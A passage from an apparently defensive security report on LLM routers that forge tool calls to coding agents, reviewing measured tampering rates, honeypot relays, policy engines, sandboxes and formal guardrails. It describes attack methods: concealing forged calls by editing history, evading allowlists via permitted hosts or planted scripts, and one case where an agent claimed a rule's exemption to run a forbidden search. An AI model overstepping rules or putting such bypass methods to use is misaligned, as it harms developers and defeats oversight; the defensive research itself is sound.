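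Timing probably matters as well. Fu and colleagues represent the state of the project's files after turn t as

Sₜ = eₜ(Sₜ₋₁)

where eₜ is the effect of the actions that the client executed on that turn. A forged call changes the state from which all later turns start. They expect a forged call at an early planning turn to redirect the tool use that follows, whereas one near the end may alter only a narrow operation.

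The client's code places some limits on an attacker at the endpoint, who can only respond to the client's requests. The attacker can prolong a task by forging the stop reason, but a limit on steps or cost still ends it, because the client counts the steps itself. These limits no longer help once a forged command has given the attacker another way into the machine.

### Hiding the forged call from the model

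A forged call and its result stay in the conversation history, which is a problem for an attacker who wants the honest model to keep working. If the router forwards the next request unchanged, the model receives a record in which it appears to have run PLACEHOLDER-COMMAND. It has no separate memory of the earlier turn, so it cannot confirm that the record is wrong. It might carry on, or it might flag the command as unrelated to the build.

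The router can avoid this by removing the forged call and its result from the history before forwarding the request. The provider then receives a conversation in which the model requested only example-package. The model's next explanation will not mention the forged call because the model has no record of it. If the response does mention something odd, the router can edit that too.

This possibility follows from the architecture. Luo and colleagues assume an attacker who can replace messages in either direction, which includes removing part of the history, but they do not report testing this. The nearest demonstration is Obsidian Security's attack through LiteLLM, in which the researchers rewrote the context that a safety check relied on. The attack shows that someone who controls a gateway can edit what a model reads as well as what it writes, but not that they could keep up a false history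 over a long session.

That would be harder, because the forged call has real effects on the developer's machine. If it changed a file, the model may later read that file and find contents that don't fit its history. The router would then also have to edit the file's contents in the tool result and keep every later result consistent with the edit. A mistake could make the model request a change to a line that no longer exists, and the client would report an error.

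Editing the history also leaves the forged call and its output in the client's own record, while the provider receives a conversation without them. Comparing the two would expose the tampering, but the developer usually has only the client's record, and the provider has only the requests it received.

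## How often routers have been caught tampering

The main evidence on how often routers forge tool calls is a study of 428 routers by Liu and colleagues, published in April 2026. They bought access to 28 routers on Taobao and Xianyu, two Chinese online marketplaces, and from shops hosted by Shopify. They collected 400 free ones from public communities. Most of the routers came from Chinese-language sources, and two open-source templates, sub2api and New API, dominate the free set.

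### Testing 428 routers

According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, which was written from the study's full text, the researchers put each router through four steps.

1. They registered an account and obtained a credential for it.
2. They ran a coding agent through the router on a random selection of their own tasks and tasks from TerminalBench 2.0, a public benchmark of command-line work. Such tasks lead an agent to run shell commands, install packages and handle files, which gives a dishonest router something to alter.
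3. They executed every tool call that came back, inside a sandbox that watched for network connections, file changes and unusual processes.
4. A second agent reviewed the runs that looked suspicious and labelled each one benign rewriting, potentially malicious or confirmed malicious.

The benign label is needed because routers alter responses for ordinary reasons, such as converting one provider's format into another's. Liu and colleagues counted a router as injecting malicious code only if it turned a tool call into an attacker-controlled command or dependency.

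To catch routers that steal secrets, the researchers sent AWS canary credentials through them as bait. These are keys to Amazon's cloud service that exist only to be monitored, so any use of one is suspicious. If AWS showed activity with a key after it passed through a router, the researchers counted that router as having touched the key. They also planted the private key to a wallet holding a small amount of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which anyone with the key could spend.

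This method detects a stolen credential only when someone uses it, so an operator who copied the keys and saved them for later would not appear in the count.

The table gives the results with 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the counts by the exact binomial method.

| Behaviour | Paid routers (of 28) | 95% interval | Free routers (of 400) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code | 1 (3.6%) | 0.1% to 18% | 8 (2.0%) | 0.9% to 3.9% |
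| Injected it only under some condition | 0 | 0% to 12% | 2 (0.5%) | 0.06% to 1.8% |
| Touched an AWS canary credential | 0 | 0% to 12% | 17 (4.3%) | 2.5% to 6.7% |
| Drained the Ethereum wallet | 0 | 0% to 12% | 1 (0.3%) | 0.01% to 1.4% |

The two routers that injected code conditionally are among the eight free ones in the first row. One did not tamper with the first 50 requests, so the researchers must have sent it more than 50 to catch it. The other injected code only when a session seemed to be in high-autonomy mode and the project was written in Rust or Go. The stolen Ethereum was worth less than $50.

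These counts cover routers that sent forged calls, which do not always lead to a hijacked agent. Liu and colleagues tested how often an altered call reaches the agent in a usable form. With their research proxy, Mine, they sent 1,000 requests per type of attack through each of four agents: Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw and OpenCode. None of the four checked response integrity. The altered call was usable in 100% of cases for ordinary payload injection and 99.6% when the proxy swapped a package name. The researchers note that a permission prompt or a sandbox might still have stopped the agent from acting on it.

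#### Nine routers or 26

One of the study's co-authors has publicly given a figure of 26 routers, which probably combines the nine that injected code with the 17 that touched canary credentials. Fu and colleagues report that the same study found nine routers injecting code and 18 abusing credentials. The 18 must include the router that drained the wallet.

The totals don't show whether any router appears in more than one category. The number of routers caught doing something malicious is therefore between 18, if the categories overlap as much as possible, and 27, if they don't overlap at all. That is between 4.2% and 6.3% of the 428 routers. For forged tool calls alone, the figure is 9 routers, or 2.1%.

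An early version of *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* wrongly said that 17 of the 28 paid routers had touched the planted credentials. All 17 were free routers, and the author later corrected the error.

### What the counts support

The study shows that some routers sold or offered for free in 2026 were forging tool calls. It is much weaker evidence of how many do so, particularly among paid routers.

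The interval for paid routers is wide because it rests on one case in 28. Its lower end is the rate p at which a sample of 28 would contain at least one injecting router only 2.5% of the time:

1 − (1 − p)²⁸ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.1%

Its upper end is the rate at which the sample would contain no more than one only 2.5% of the time:

(1 − p)²⁸ + 28p(1 − p)²⁷ = 0.025, so p ≈ 18%

The result is compatible with about one paid router in a thousand injecting code, and also with more than one in six doing so. It also doesn't show that paid routers are worse than free ones. If 2% of paid routers injected code, the same share as in the free set, a sample of 28 would include at least one that did about 43% of the time.

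The absence of credential theft among the 28 paid routers is weak evidence that paid routers are safer. At the rate found in the free set, there would be about a 30% chance of seeing no theft in a sample that small. The researchers conclude that paying for access makes the service more stable but does not prove that tool calls arrive unaltered.

All these intervals assume a random sample, but *The Cost of Proxies* calls this one a convenience sample from the part of the market most likely to cause trouble. The researchers left out enterprise gateways and invitation-only services, and they mention LiteLLM and OpenRouter without testing them. A company that runs its own gateway can't use 2% as an estimate of its risk, because the study included no such gateways.

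The routers may not be independent. If several of the eight free ones used the same dishonest supplier, the study counted one attacker several times, and its intervals are too narrow. It would be unfair to blame the eight operators, since a router further along the chain could have changed the call or copied the key.

Other errors make the count too low. If π is the share of routers that inject code under some circumstances and s is the chance that the tests set off such a router, then the expected observed share is

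π × s

With an observed share of 2.1%, π would be 4.2% if s were one half and 21% if s were one tenth, but nobody knows s. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests were finite and that routers may have had conditions the tests never met, including more in the two routers they caught. The 2.1% is best read as a minimum for these 428 routers during the test period.

The share of routers caught tampering can also differ from the share of users affected. *The Cost of Proxies* mentions a survey in which some Taobao sellers had more than 30,000 repeat purchases, yet each such seller would count the same as a free router with hardly any users. The number of people at risk depends on how many used the nine injecting routers, and estimating it would require traffic data, which the counts don't include.

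The study also seems to have covered only a small part of the market. Cimpanu (2026), in *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity*, reports that the security firm Team Cymru found over 10,000 proxy servers hiding malicious AI activity that originated in China, though one service may use many servers. The finding concerns people who use proxies to conceal their own activity, so it does not measure the rate of forged calls.

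### How honest routers get drawn in

Liu and colleagues ran two more experiments, which they call poisoning studies, to see how a router that isn't malicious can still expose its users.

In the first, they leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups that router operators use. Other people used the key to generate 100 million tokens with GPT-5.4. The traffic included more than seven Codex sessions, at least one of which contained several credentials. The people in those sessions may not have known that their requests were going through a stranger's account.

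The researchers could not always tell whether the traffic came from a router operator using the key directly, an unrelated person, or a relay further along a chain. The experiment also does not demonstrate control of an endpoint, because the owner of a leaked key may be able to see the requests made with it but does not relay the responses, and so can't change a tool call.

The decoy relays in the second experiment did handle responses. The researchers set up vulnerable copies of claude-relay-service on 20 domains, and copies of Sub2API and CLIProxyAPI with weak passwords on 20 IP addresses. The decoys received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 IP addresses. Some of these were probably routine internet scanning, but the decoys later became part of relay paths that real agents used.

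They served about 2 billion billed tokens and exposed roughly 13 gigabytes of prompts and responses. In this traffic the researchers found 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or hosts. All 440 sessions offered a way to run shell commands, and 401 (91%) were in high-autonomy mode. Liu and colleagues note that an ordinary forged command would have been enough to attack those 401 sessions, without triggers or disguises. The researchers kept only aggregate data and salted hashes (scrambled fingerprints of the originals).

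These experiments show that an attacker can get real agent traffic by leaving a weak relay on the internet and waiting. *The Cost of Proxies* considers them more worrying than the nine injecting routers and says that they measure the probability of a normal router being pulled into an attack. They can't measure that probability, because nobody knows how many routers had the chance to use the leaked key or the decoys and did not. The 91% figure describes sessions that reached badly secured relays and may not apply to Codex users in general.

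### A later test that found no injection

Wu and colleagues later tested 20 relays selling access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, and confirmed no injected content in 3,332 responses. They sampled a different part of the market, excluding relays that required cryptocurrency, a large deposit or a non-English interface. Half of the relays they tested charged at least as much as the official providers.

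In each of two rounds, 11 to 18 days apart, the researchers asked for help with code and software installation, with 50 requests planned for each combination of relay and model. Automatic filters flagged responses with lookalike package names, unexpected web domains, risky commands or encoded text. The researchers then read the flagged responses in context and judged them all harmless. Of the 64 flagged in the first round, 16 came from the official providers, so the filters evidently flag many ordinary answers.

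Wu and colleagues calculate an upper limit of 0.09% for the share of responses with a confirmed injection, at 95% confidence and assuming that responses are independent. The limit is much less informative about relays, because the first round of the check covered only 19. This result doesn't conflict with the earlier sample, in which 2.1% of relays injected code. At that rate, about two in three random samples of 19 relays would include none that injected code.

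The requests were also less likely to set off a conditional attack. Each was a standalone request with no tool execution, secrets or long conversation, so a router that attacks only during high-autonomy sessions on Rust projects would not have tampered with them. Wu and colleagues say that their result is compatible with attacks in such settings, and that their rates cannot be pooled with those of other studies because the samples and workloads differ.

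Other discrepancies were much more common in these tests. In the first round, nine of the 20 relays gave less accurate answers than the official provider for at least one model. Seven of the nine were among the ten cheaper relays, although the difference between the price groups could be chance (p = 0.07). A relay might have substituted a cheaper model, but changing the instructions or settings could also make answers less accurate.

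Five relays also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official provider did for identical requests. These relays could have added hidden instructions to the requests or overstated their token counts. Hidden instructions matter more for agents because they can influence which tool calls the model makes.

Some relays returned tool calls despite a setting that disabled them, but the details make this look less alarming. There were 30 such calls, 24 of them from a single relay, and all were to "noop", an unused tool that the researchers had declared in the request. The researchers could not tell whether a relay had altered the response or the model had ignored the setting.

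Accuracy results also changed between the two rounds, with seven of the 35 retested combinations of relay and model gaining or losing a flag for inaccurate answers. Some of these changes were small and near the threshold, so the relay itself may not have changed. Still, a router that passes a test one month may behave differently the next, and the counts by Liu and colleagues are already several months old.

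### The claim of a 6-terabyte leak

In September 2026, a claim spread that a researcher had obtained about 6 terabytes of data from an LLM router. *Исследователь купил 6 ТБ данных Anthropic Claude с китайского LLM-маршрутизатора* (Dexter, 2026) reports that the data came from a Chinese router for Claude, and that the researcher bought it and found keys to systems at Xiaomi, Huawei and government institutions.

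虎嗅网's *"中转站6TB"泄露事件揭示* (2026), an opinion article on a Chinese news site, lists keys, VPN settings and code repository tokens said to be enough to take over internal systems at 19 technology companies and seven research or other major institutions. (These 26 organisations are unrelated to the figure of 26 routers.) The article describes the story as a claim circulating in technology circles. It includes no independent examination of the data and no statement from any of the organisations it names, so its account rests on the researcher's word.

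The claim is plausible, since a router handles this kind of material in plain text. If true, it would be evidence that someone stored and sold users' traffic, including working credentials, but not that anyone forged tool calls. The case therefore shouldn't be counted among the nine routers that injected code.

There is stronger evidence for a separate leak. Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* reports that the outlet's own researchers found 22.72 terabytes of user data in publicly accessible storage belonging to 302.ai, which resells access to many models. Most of the data was images, video and audio, but it also included more than 144,000 chat logs with users' prompts and the models' replies. TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* dates the discovery to early August 2026 and says the company closed the storage about a month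 later. Cybernews thinks the exposure was probably accidental and has no evidence that anyone malicious downloaded the files.

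## What a policy engine and a sandbox still block

A client that cannot verify who wrote a tool call can still refuse to run it, or run it where it can do little harm. A policy engine is code outside the model that checks each call against fixed rules and blocks any that break them. A sandbox uses the operating system to limit which files and network addresses an executed command can reach. These controls help only when someone turns them on and sets them up well. The four coding agents that Fu and colleagues tested denied none of the forged calls until the researchers added extra defences.

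### How a policy engine decides

The policy engine runs in the client, after the client parses a response and before it executes the tool. A router may already have altered the call by then. The engine checks the tool's name and arguments, along with any information the client holds locally, such as the location of the project folder. It then allows the call, denies it or escalates it, which usually means asking the user.

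A rule about the tool's name is enough for a narrow tool, but a shell tool needs rules about its arguments because it can run the tests or delete the project. For a shell command, the policy engine might check the web domains and package names against a list. For a file edit, it might work out the full path and check that the file is in the project folder.

Some engines use a denylist, which blocks known dangerous patterns and lets everything else through. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) describes a denylist in which each pattern comes from a type of past supply-chain incident. One pattern blocks commands that download a script and immediately run it, and another blocks writes to locations from which the system automatically starts programs. The patterns apply to every agent, including those that direct other agents.

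Denylists tend to have gaps. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes ShellSieve, a tool that uses a language model to suggest ways around a denylist and runs the commands in a sandbox to confirm that they work. Of 1,709 denylists collected from GitHub, between 69.0% and 98.6% were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. If the client reports each refusal as a tool result, an attacker at the endpoint also learns which attempts failed.

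The alternative is default deny, in which the engine refuses or escalates every call that no rule allows. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* combines the two approaches. The organisation forbids access to critical files outside the project, and users cannot override this. Within the project, the agent can read and write any file except configuration files. The organisation allows specific exceptions, such as reading one key that a task needs, and the user must approve anything else case by case.

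A policy engine also needs to fail closed, meaning that it denies a call whenever it can't reach a decision. In Claude Code, a developer can add a policy check as a PreToolUse hook, a program that the client runs before a tool call. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* warns that Claude Code blocks the call only if the hook returns a denial or a particular exit code. If the hook crashes or times out, the call continues through the normal permission process, and in a session that approves calls automatically, it runs. A mistyped path to the hook silently disables the check.

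### What a rule can safely depend on

A rule holds against a hostile endpoint only if client-side code enforces it and the rule needs nothing the endpoint asserts.

Claude Code's plan mode fails the first condition. It is meant to keep the agent from changing anything while it plans, but Fu and colleagues found that forged calls still ran because the restriction exists only in the prompt, which an attacker who writes the response can ignore.

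*Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) tests written rules and rules in code against harmful requests. In one case, the agent claimed a written rule's exemption for authorised defenders and ran a forbidden search, whereas a rule in code stopped the same command before it ran. In another, the written rule led the agent to refuse, but the rule in code missed the attack. Written rules can therefore be the better defence when the attacker has to go through the model, but they do nothing against a forged call that bypasses the model.

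The second condition excludes any evidence that the attacker can write. Many tool calls include a short description of their purpose. In the experiments by Fu and colleagues, one forged call sends a credentials file to an outside server with the description "Audit and verify credentials". An engine that relaxed its rules for security audits would let this call through. The condition also excludes risk labels in the response and messages in the conversation history stating that the user has approved the action. Obsidian Security's researchers exploited a safety check's reliance on such evidence by rewriting the context it used.

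The command itself also comes from the endpoint, but an engine can still apply rules to it. The client runs exactly the command the engine inspects, so the attacker can't pass one command to the engine and another to the client. The engine may still misjudge what the command will do.

Rules can also draw on records that the endpoint doesn't control. *NetInjectBench* (2026) tests prompt injection against agents that manage computer networks. In one of its tests, a fixed allowlist blocked all 30 legitimate high-impact changes, while a policy gate that checked each change against an external approval record allowed all 30. The gate also blocked every tested call that didn't match its record. This approach should also work against forged calls if the client gets the record over a connection that bypasses the router. It fails if the attacker can edit the record, a case that *NetInjectBench* leaves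 out of scope.

The rules also need protection. Coding agents often keep their settings, including lists of allowed commands, in files inside the project. If the agent can edit those files, an attacker can use one forged call to change the rules and another to do what the rules had forbidden. NVIDIA therefore recommends blocking an agent's edits to its own configuration, with no option to approve them, and having users make such changes by hand.

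### Six forged calls against a small policy

Suppose the developer with the failing build writes this policy:

1. The file tools can read and edit anything in the project folder except the agent's settings.
2. The shell tool can run the project's build and test commands.
3. The shell tool can install packages named on a list.
4. The shell tool can transfer files to and from two hosts, packages.example and code.example.
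5. The engine denies everything else.

The developer then adds a sandbox. Commands, and any programs they start, can now write files only in the project folder, read files only there and in the system's own software, and connect only to the two listed hosts. The operating system enforces these limits. The table shows what happens to six forged calls or short sequences of calls, with inert placeholders for the attacker's content.

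| Forged call | Policy engine alone | With the sandbox added |
|---|---|---|
| Download a script from unknown.example and run it | Blocks it, because the host is not listed | Would block the download anyway |
| Install PLACEHOLDER-PACKAGE, whose name differs from example-package by one letter | Blocks it, because the name is not listed | Adds little, because the package comes from a listed host |
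| Edit a startup file in the developer's home folder | Blocks it, because the file is outside the project | Also stops a program from making the same edit |
| Add PLACEHOLDER-CODE to a test file, then run the tests | Allows both calls | The code runs, but can't change files outside the project or contact other hosts |
| Upload a key file from the project to the attacker's account on code.example | Allows it, because the host is listed | Allows it, because the file is in the project and the host is listed |
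| Change the project's login code to accept PLACEHOLDER-PASSWORD | Allows it, because the file is in the project | Allows it for the same reason |

The policy engine blocks three of the six calls. Each of these three names a host, package or path that the engine can look up.

The upload to code.example gets through because the policy allows traffic by host, and an allowed host may have millions of users. A narrower rule could allow only the company's own account there, but the attacker would still get the key, because the agent can read the file with an ordinary permitted call and the client then sends the contents to the endpoint as a tool result. The only reliable protection is to keep the key out of the project folder.

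The change to the login code is harder to block, because a coding agent's job is to change code. The engine could search each edit for suspicious content, but such searches can easily miss harmful code. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* describes a rule in code that failed to catch a request for a software package whose installation script steals cloud credentials and gives itself more privileges. The rule looked for a credential name and a privilege-related keyword together, but the harmful code was spread over several lines of a large file, so the rule never matched.

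### Two allowlists in tests

Liu and colleagues tested a fail-closed gate much like the example's rules on hosts and packages. It blocks shell commands that download from unlisted domains or install unlisted packages. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* reports that the test used 1,000 harmless commands and 1,000 attacks, half with an injected payload and half with a substituted package. The gate blocked all the attacks and 1.0% of the harmless commands. All the false positives were installers downloading from mirror sites (alternative servers with copies of the same files) missing from the list.

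A rate of 1% sounds low, but most commands that an agent runs are legitimate. If π is the share of commands that are forged, h is the share of forged commands that the gate blocks and f is the share of legitimate commands that it blocks, then the probability that a blocked command is forged is

hπ / (hπ + f(1 − π))

With h = 100%, f = 1% and one forged command in 10,000, only about 1% of blocked commands are forged. A developer would see about 100 false alarms for each real attack, and might start approving blocked commands without reading them. The false alarm rate should fall as the developer adds the missing mirrors, but each added host is another that an attacker can use.

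A more serious limit on the perfect score is that the researchers generated all the test commands with their own scripts, and both kinds of attack used an unlisted domain or package, which is exactly what the gate checks for. They also ran a simple test in which the attacker knows about the gate. This attacker either hosts the payload on an allowed domain or places a script on the machine for a harmless-looking command to run later, and the gate stopped none of these attacks. Liu and colleagues still call the gate the strongest control that users can deploy immediately, but describe it as a coarse filter.

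The gate was not tested against conditional delivery, in which a router tampers only when some condition holds. Conditions help a router look honest during an audit, but the gate checks every call in normal use, so the results would probably be the same.

#### A much lower score

Fu and colleagues tested a similar allowlist in Claude Code using SIDEL, their framework for inserting forged calls into recorded agent sessions. They ran each of their 400 forged calls on three programming tasks at each level of tampering, for 1,200 runs per level. The tampering replaces the response at L1, appends a call at L2, rewrites the text to match at L3, and regenerates the whole response at L4. The last column of the table adds the two counts of denied calls.

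| Level | Forged calls denied | Share of 1,200 | Legitimate calls denied | All denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 419 | 34.9% | 231 | 650 |
| L2 | 529 | 44.1% | 224 | 753 |
| L3 | 373 | 31.1% | 292 | 665 |
| L4 | 369 | 30.8% | 287 | 656 |

The allowlist denied fewer than half of the forged calls at every level, probably mainly because 123 of the 400 calls create or edit a file, and the allowlist checks only the domains in a command's web addresses and the package names in installation commands. If all the denials were shell commands, the allowlist stopped between 44% and 64% of the forged shell commands. The other forged shell commands presumably contained no unlisted domain or package name that the allowlist could detect.

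If O(a) is the set of domains and packages that a call a names, and W is the allowlist, the rule is

permit a if O(a) ⊆ W

When a call names no domain or package, O(a) is empty, and the rule permits the call because the empty set is a subset of every list. Fu and colleagues don't explicitly address this case, but their low scores fit this reading. On that reading, the check blocks only calls that name an unlisted domain or package. A policy like the developer's, which also lists the commands that can run, would have stopped more of these attacks but would also have caused more refusals.

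The allowlist already seems to refuse legitimate calls often, about once every four or five runs. Such calls made up between 30% and 44% of its denials. This range can't be compared directly with the 1.0% from Liu and colleagues, which is a share of all harmless commands rather than of all denials.

#### Why the score changed with the tampering level

The allowlist is deterministic, so it should give the same result for the same call. Fu and colleagues used the same 400 forged calls at every level, and they state that the arguments stay fixed even at L4, where a model rewrites the surrounding text. The rewriting should make no difference, because the allowlist doesn't process that text. Yet it denied 160 more forged calls at L2 than at L4, and the paper doesn't explain why.

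The number of legitimate calls denied also rose, from 224 at L2 to 292 at L3. Nobody had tampered with those calls, so the way the router disguised the forged call can't be the whole explanation. The calls reaching the allowlist must have differed between levels, or the researchers must have counted them differently.

The way malicious calls were counted could account for much of it. The paper specifies exactly one forged call per run in one place but at least one malicious call per run elsewhere. It labels the calls before the injection as benign but is less clear about how it labels those after. The total number of denials was almost the same at L1, L3 and L4, so some calls may have counted as malicious at one level and benign at another. That doesn't explain the extra hundred or so denials at L2. Some runs may also have failed before the forged call reached the allowlist, especially at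 L3 and L4, which need an extra model call to prepare the response.

The figures are enough to show that this allowlist misses most of these forged calls. They are not evidence that polishing the text helps a forged call get past an allowlist, even though the lowest scores are at L3 and L4.

### Sequences of permitted calls

The attacker who planted a script and ran it later got past the gate with commands that each looked harmless. The edited test file in the worked example gets through the same way. To judge a policy, the developer has to consider everything an attacker could do with a series of permitted calls.

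Let s₀ be the state of the developer's machine, and of any accounts the agent can use, when the attack begins. Let P(s) be the set of calls that the policy permits in state s, and let δ(s, a) be the state after the client executes call a. The states that the attacker can bring about in at most n calls are then

R₀ = {s₀}

Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ ∪ {δ(s, a) : s ∈ Rₙ and a ∈ P(s)}

The attacker's reach, R, is the union of all these sets, meaning every state obtainable by some sequence of permitted calls. If B is the set of states that the developer wants to prevent, the policy is safe only if R and B have no state in common:

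R ∩ B = ∅

A developer who considers each permitted call on its own checks only R₁, the states that are one call away. Suppose e adds the attacker's code to a test file and t runs the tests. After e alone, the code has not run, and after t alone, only the original tests have run, so neither state is in B. The state after both calls, δ(δ(s₀, e), t), is in B because the attacker's code has run.

Checking every sequence is not practical. Even 20 permitted calls allow 20⁵, or 3.2 million, sequences of five. A real coding agent has far more options, since an edit can put any text in a file.

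Once a coding agent can edit a program and run it, the attacker can have it run any program, and the rules about shell commands no longer limit what happens. NVIDIA makes a similar point about subprocesses, the programs that a command starts. A policy engine can inspect the command before it runs, but not what the command does afterwards. The attacker can then do roughly whatever the operating system lets the agent's programs do, which on an ordinary laptop is almost everything the developer can do.

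The engine could forbid running the tests after any edit, but then the agent couldn't check its own work. The engine could instead base its decisions on earlier events in the session, for example by cutting off network access once a command has read a secret. Information-flow systems develop this idea further by tracking sensitive or untrusted data through a session.

### Making the reach smaller

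A policy engine reduces the attacker's reach by removing calls from P(s). A sandbox changes δ so that the calls the engine allows have less effect. For example, the edited test still runs in the sandbox, but it can't install a program that runs at startup.

Claude Code includes such a sandbox for shell commands. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, the user defines which files and network domains commands can access, and the operating system enforces these limits on each command and every process it starts. The sandbox relies on existing tools, Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Commands can't change files outside the current folder without explicit permission. They can reach the internet only through a proxy server outside the sandbox, which Anthropic designed to allow approved domains and prompt the user about new ones.

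Codex also has a sandbox, and *Router-Side Injection* (2026) recommends Codex's built-in defences to reduce exposure to a malicious router. Like Claude Code's controls, they protect only developers who leave them on.

Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands doesn't confine its built-in tools, hooks or MCP servers (separate programs that give an agent extra tools). Anthropic advises users to run the whole Claude Code process in a sandbox or container if they want to confine those as well. Of the 400 calls in the experiments by Fu and colleagues, 123 are file operations, which use the file tools rather than the shell. A sandbox that covers only shell commands would leave forged calls like these to the client's own permission rules.

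#### Files and networks

NVIDIA considers three restrictions mandatory: no network access except to approved locations, no writing outside the project, and no changes to the agent's configuration files. It recommends but does not require limits on reading files outside the project. This ranking makes sense for prompt injection, NVIDIA's main concern, because an attacker who hides instructions in a web page still needs a way to send stolen data out, and the network restriction can block that.

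The client sends the output of each command to the endpoint, so a hostile endpoint receives any data that output contains. No network limit can prevent this without stopping the agent. Limits on reading should therefore also be mandatory for anyone worried about the endpoint. A sandbox that restricts only writing would leave the developer's saved passwords and other projects exposed.

Network limits still help against a hostile endpoint. They can stop a forged command from downloading a larger program, opening a remote connection or attacking other machines on the company's network. If a program keeps running after the session ends, they also cut it off from the attacker, because the client no longer sends its output to the endpoint.

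#### Credentials

A sandbox can't undo actions on remote systems. If the agent holds a credential that can delete the company's databases, one permitted command to a permitted host could delete them. NVIDIA recommends starting the sandbox with few or no credentials and adding only those the current task needs, ideally as short-lived tokens from a separate service. Such a token might only let the agent read one code repository for an hour.

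The short lifetime helps mainly against attackers who collect tokens and try to use them after they expire. An attacker at the endpoint can act within seconds, while the token is still valid, so narrow permissions matter more in that case. NVIDIA also suggests keeping credentials where the agent can't access them directly. A forged command might then use a credential, but it couldn't print it for the attacker to copy.

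#### Limits of the sandbox

Seatbelt, bubblewrap and ordinary containers all share the host computer's kernel, the core of its operating system. A flaw in the kernel could let an attacker's program escape the sandbox, and a coding agent gives the attacker many chances to run programs that look for such a flaw. NVIDIA recommends a virtual machine, which has its own kernel. It also suggests regularly deleting and rebuilding the sandbox, which would remove any malicious package that a forged call had installed there.

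*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* describes YoloFS, whose developers reviewed 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks. They found that users often had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted file access and constantly approving its actions. YoloFS instead holds the agent's changes in a staging area and keeps snapshots so that the user can undo them. A user who noticed a forged deletion could undo it, but YoloFS can't take back a secret that the attacker has already read.

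NVIDIA argues that operating-system limits should make rules about individual commands redundant, though still useful as a backup. That seems right for downloads from unknown hosts and edits outside the project, but not for the look-alike package. At the operating-system level, installing that package looks like an ordinary connection to the package index, so only a check of the package's name can catch the substitution.

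The sandbox's benefit is hard to quantify because neither Liu and colleagues nor Fu and colleagues measured how much harm a sandbox prevents, and their main metrics would not capture it. The defence success rate in SIDEL counts only calls denied before execution, so a sandbox that let every forged command run but contained all of its effects would score 0%.

### Formal guardrails

A formal guardrail tries to prove that R ∩ B is empty instead of testing examples. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents one called ePCA, which is designed for an adversarial model that knows all the rules and can spread a harmful plan over many innocent-looking steps. Because the design already assumes that whoever requests an action is hostile, it should apply equally to a forged call.

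The guardrail keeps a simplified record of the system's state, with only the attributes that matter for security. For each requested action, it takes these steps:

1. It rejects the action unless it fits a fixed format with a small set of fields.
2. It translates those fields into a logical formula by fixed rules, without using a language model.
3. It asks a solver, a program that tests whether logical conditions can all hold at once, to check the combined formula.
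4. It runs the action if the solver finds a solution and blocks it if the solver finds a contradiction.

In symbols, the solver checks

C = s ∧ ⟦j⟧ ∧ Φ

where s is the current state, ⟦j⟧ is the translation of the requested action j, Φ is the set of safety rules and ∧ means "and". The model can attach its own argument that an action is safe, but the guardrail ignores this and works from the action's actual parameters. It therefore meets the condition that a rule should need nothing the endpoint asserts.

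Bank transfers show why the state matters. Suppose a rule limits each transfer to 1,000 dollars. An attacker can make ten transfers of 900 dollars, each within the limit, and take 9,000 dollars. If xᵢ is the amount of the i-th transfer and L is the limit, a check on single calls requires only

xᵢ ≤ L for each i

If the state includes the running total, the guardrail can instead require

x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≤ L

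and block the second transfer.

The safety proof works by induction. The system starts in a safe state. If it is safe after k actions, the next action either fails the check and changes nothing, or passes it and leads to a state that also satisfies the rules. Every state the agent can reach is therefore safe, however many actions it takes.

Wu and colleagues tested the guardrail against attempts to split up transfers and a 12-round attempt to steal data from a simulated company network. No attack succeeded, and in the transfer tests the guardrail blocked no legitimate transactions. The logical check took 0.44 milliseconds on average. Wu and colleagues present these tests as illustrations of the mechanism, not as a benchmark, so the results do not estimate how well it would perform in general use.

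The proof assumes that every action goes through the guardrail, that the attacker cannot change the rules or the recorded state, and that the formula describes everything the action does. The first two assumptions are realistic for a well-built client. The third is reasonable for a bank transfer, which has an amount, a sender and a recipient. It is much harder to satisfy for a command that runs a project's tests, because the effects depend on all the code in the project, and no method can predict what every program will do.

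An incomplete formula also weakens the check. A solution to C shows only that the action and the safety rules are compatible. If the formula leaves some of the action's effects open, the solver may find a safe outcome even though an unsafe one is also possible. To rule this out, the guardrail would need a stricter check that no possible outcome breaks the rules.

A sandbox could supply part of the missing description. The guardrail can't predict what the tests will do, but if the operating system confines them, the guardrail can assume the worst those limits allow, which is that the tests might change any file in the project and send anything they can read to a listed host. A proof based on that assumption could cover the developer's other files and the rest of the company's network, but it could not rule out a change to the project's login code, because the agent needs permission to make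 such changes.

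## Prompt-injection defences when the endpoint is hostile

Policy engines and sandboxes treat a tool call the same way whoever wrote it. Many defences against prompt injection, however, are designed for an attacker who can write web pages, emails and files but not the model's responses. An attacker at the endpoint can write those responses too, so any protection the model provides is lost. The parts of a defence that run in the client still work, but some now rely on information the attacker supplies.

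### Defences inside the model

*Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) separates defences that change how the model reads its input from those that control what the agent executes. In the first group, instruction-hierarchy training teaches the model to rank system and user instructions above those in outside data. StruQ puts instructions and data in separate channels and fine-tunes the model to resist injected instructions. Spotlighting marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions.

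None of these defences stops a forged call. Code on the user's side can add Spotlighting's marks, but they work only if the model follows them. A rule in the system prompt (the standing instructions sent with each request) has the same weakness, which is why Claude Code's plan mode doesn't stop forged calls.

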